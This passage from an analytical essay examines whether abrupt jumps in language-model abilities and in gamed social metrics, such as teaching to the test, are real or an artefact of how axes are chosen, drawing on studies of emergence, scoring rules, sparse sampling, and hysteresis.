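Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, plotted training on a linear axis and found an abrupt change in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. The change appeared only in measures of the words the model produced, such as their average length and how many were correct, and not in the standard loss curves, which track prediction error. Even with a linear training axis, whether the change was visible depended on what was plotted on the vertical axis.

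Newer experiments challenge both camps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded at an addition task and a group that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the fraction of successful runs mostly rose gradually. They also randomly reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times, each time retraining the whole model on a data mixture with 10% exam questions. The runs again split into two groups, even when they measured prediction error instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule had not caused the split.

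A plot with one run at each size can show a jump that averaging over many runs would smooth away. The same can happen with a social metric, because a country has only one history and there are no other runs to average. The chance that its schools switch to teaching to the test could grow slowly with the stakes, even if the switch itself is sudden.

Averaging may also explain why surveys of many models find little abruptness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study by Sun and Wang that covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. It also cites Gu and colleagues, who found abrupt changes in how much a model memorizes as its size or its mix of training data varies. Those changes persisted when the researchers measured prediction error, which is a continuous score.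 Scoring rules therefore explain many of the original curves, but not all the abrupt changes found since.

### Is smoothness only a convention?

The rule for changing axes suggests a sceptical argument about social metrics:

1. Nobody has an agreed unit for optimization pressure. The available measures only rank situations by how much pressure they contain.
2. If two measures give the same ranking, neither is a better measure of pressure than the other.
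3. For any continuous, rising curve, some measure with the same ranking turns it into a straight line, and another makes it as steep as one likes at any chosen point.
4. Whether divergence grows gradually or abruptly is therefore a convention.

The third premise is a mathematical fact. Plotting divergence against itself straightens a rising curve, and squeezing part of the axis makes the curve steeper there. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it covers only the shape of continuous curves, so a jump or a fall in the target would still be a fact about the world.

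The second premise is weaker, because an axis can have merits besides ranking situations correctly. One is that different optimizers fall on a single curve. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models on the same mix of text, varying their size and the amount of training. When they plotted test results against training loss, the average error in predicting text, models of different sizes lay on almost the same curve. On four of the twelve tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. KL divergence lacks this merit, since Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning follow different curves when plotted against it.

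A shared curve shows that a quantity is useful, but not which scale to plot it on. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Du's models would also share a curve on that axis, but its shape would be different. As the loss falls from 3 to 2, the part below 2.2 takes up 20% of a loss axis but only 13% of a perplexity axis. Performance turns upward at the same models on both axes. This kind of corner remains after a switch to perplexity or logarithms, because those changes stretch the axis smoothly.

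The need for control is a better reason to prefer one scale. A ministry that sets teachers' bonuses needs to know how much the gap will widen if it adds another 1% of salary. That slope is a property of its schools, and replotting the curve on an axis that makes it straight would not help the ministry. Time is the relevant axis for a regulator who needs three years to pass a rule. In the worked example, divergence takes 3.7 years to go from 0.1 to 0.9, so a regulator who starts at 0.1 will have a rule in force before divergence reaches 0.9, but not if the rule takes five years to pass.

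Some measures are also available before the outcome. A company can choose next year's computing budget today, but it will learn the rise in clicks only after spending the money. Training loss is in between because developers can often forecast it. Wei notes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its computing, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the computing. Even when developers can forecast a measure, it gives limited warning if they don't know the value at which trouble starts.

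*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) shows how such a forecast can fail. Among 19 models, scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and then rose sharply. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' results on every intermediate step of a reasoning problem, but it failed on the last step, a simple division. The paper attributes the sharp rise to errors that accumulate from step to step. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter check. Researchers would fit a continuous score to the models below the apparent threshold, predict the size at which the pass-or-fail score should rise sharply, and compare the prediction with the observed jump.

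These merits can conflict. In Du's experiments, models of different sizes followed the same curve when performance was plotted against loss, but developers can't set loss directly. They can set the computing budget, but the same budget gives different losses depending on how they divide it between model size and data. The sceptical argument is therefore right that "abrupt" has no fixed meaning for a continuous curve when no purpose is given. But once someone specifies a decision, such as how far to raise bonuses or how long to wait, that decision determines which steepness matters, so the choice is no longer a matter of convention.

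### Jumps that sparse data cannot confirm

A jump remains a jump on any axis, but analysts rarely have enough data to know that they have found one. In figures that Berti and colleagues quote, GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. The figures include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so accuracy could have jumped at a single size or risen steadily by 0.44 percentage points per billion parameters, and changing the axis can't show which happened.

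A score for abruptness can also depend on which model sizes researchers test. BIG-Bench's emergence score divides the total change in performance by a typical change between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared change). Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which produces an emergence score of 8.5. If researchers add three models that score 6%, 7% and 8%, the emergence score rises to about 54. Rescaling the size axis would not change either emergence score, since the formula uses the models' order by size but not the sizes themselves.

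Finer sampling narrows the interval in which a jump could go undetected. It can't prove that a curve is continuous, but most purposes don't require that proof. If a ministry can adjust bonuses only in steps of 1% of salary, it can't tell a jump from a steep rise over 0.1% of salary, and both call for the same caution.

Some quantities have no intermediate values. A petrol market with two stations goes from one user of pricing software to two, so the rise in margins at that point has to be a step, even though the national average rises smoothly.

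### When one axis is not enough

A change of axis requires two measures that rise together. Otherwise, features of the curve that should survive the change can disappear. Wei, Tay and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, score near chance, while PaLM scores above it with only 62 billion. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A curve drawn through these models in order of size would fall, as if larger models had lost the ability. In another of their comparisons, Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but used similar computing power, so the two models are far apart on an axis of size but close together on an axis of computing power.

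Switching the axis from training updates to tokens can reverse the order of two runs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) plots the same training runs against both. If every update uses the same amount of text, the two axes differ only in their unit. But when the amount differs between runs, a run with fewer updates can have seen more data. For example, a run with 500 updates of 256 passages each has seen 128,000 passages, while a run with 1,000 updates of 64 passages each has seen 64,000.

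Social measures conflict in the same way, as when computing power grew in American manufacturing while selection for productivity weakened.

An analyst can test whether one axis is enough by looking for two cases with the same position on it but different outcomes. Training loss passed this test in Du's experiments, where all the models learned from the same mix of text. It failed in a study by Elhady and colleagues, described in Berti's survey, where two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities. Elapsed time also fails, because the gaps in Kentucky and Maine differed after the same four years. In such cases the analyst needs at least two axes, such as stakes and years, and the curve becomes a surface.

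A second axis may not be enough if the outcome depends on the order of events. Suppose each 1% of salary in bonuses widens the gap between scores and learning by 0.01 standard deviations a year, and a fifth of the existing gap fades every year. One ministry pays 1% for three years and then 4% for three. Another pays 4% first and then 1%. After six years, both have accumulated the same pressure, but the gap is 0.11 standard deviations in the first country and 0.07 in the second. An analyst who knows the rate of fading can correct the axis by giving less weight to older bonuses.

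Jumps caused by tipping points in adoption are harder to smooth out by changing the axis. In the earlier example, firms bought software once enough others used it, and a price cut lowered every firm's threshold. Suppose firms also drop the software when the share of firms using it falls below their threshold, and the price falls and then rises again.

| Average threshold | Adoption while the price falls | Adoption while the price rises again |
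|---|---|---|
| 76% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| 75% | nearly 0 | 96% |
| 30% | 0.7% | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 4% | nearly 100% |
| 24% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At an average threshold of 25%, adoption is either 4% or nearly 100%, depending on past prices. Rescaling the price axis cannot turn this into a single curve. Plotting divergence against the adoption share gives a single curve if harm depends only on how many firms use the software, but the ministry or company that sets the price does not control that share directly.

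Physicists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*, and it can help distinguish some jumps from steep slopes. When a researcher slowly reverses a setting, an outcome that depends only on the current setting retraces its path, while one with hysteresis returns by a different path. Hong and Hong describe a theoretical study of *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its examples and only much later learns the general rule. The study found both hysteresis and a discontinuous change from memorizing to generalizing.

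Lubana and colleagues compare another kind of sudden learning to percolation, the process by which random links join scattered points into one large cluster. In their model, the cluster starts growing from zero at a sharp threshold, so the curve of its size has a corner but no jump. Simple percolation also has no hysteresis, because removing the same links takes the cluster back through the same sizes.

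A government could attempt the reversal by removing the consequences attached to a test and watching whether the gap closes. The result would be hard to interpret because teachers who learned their methods under the old rules would still be teaching. If the gap persisted, the system might have tipped, or habits might only be fading slowly.
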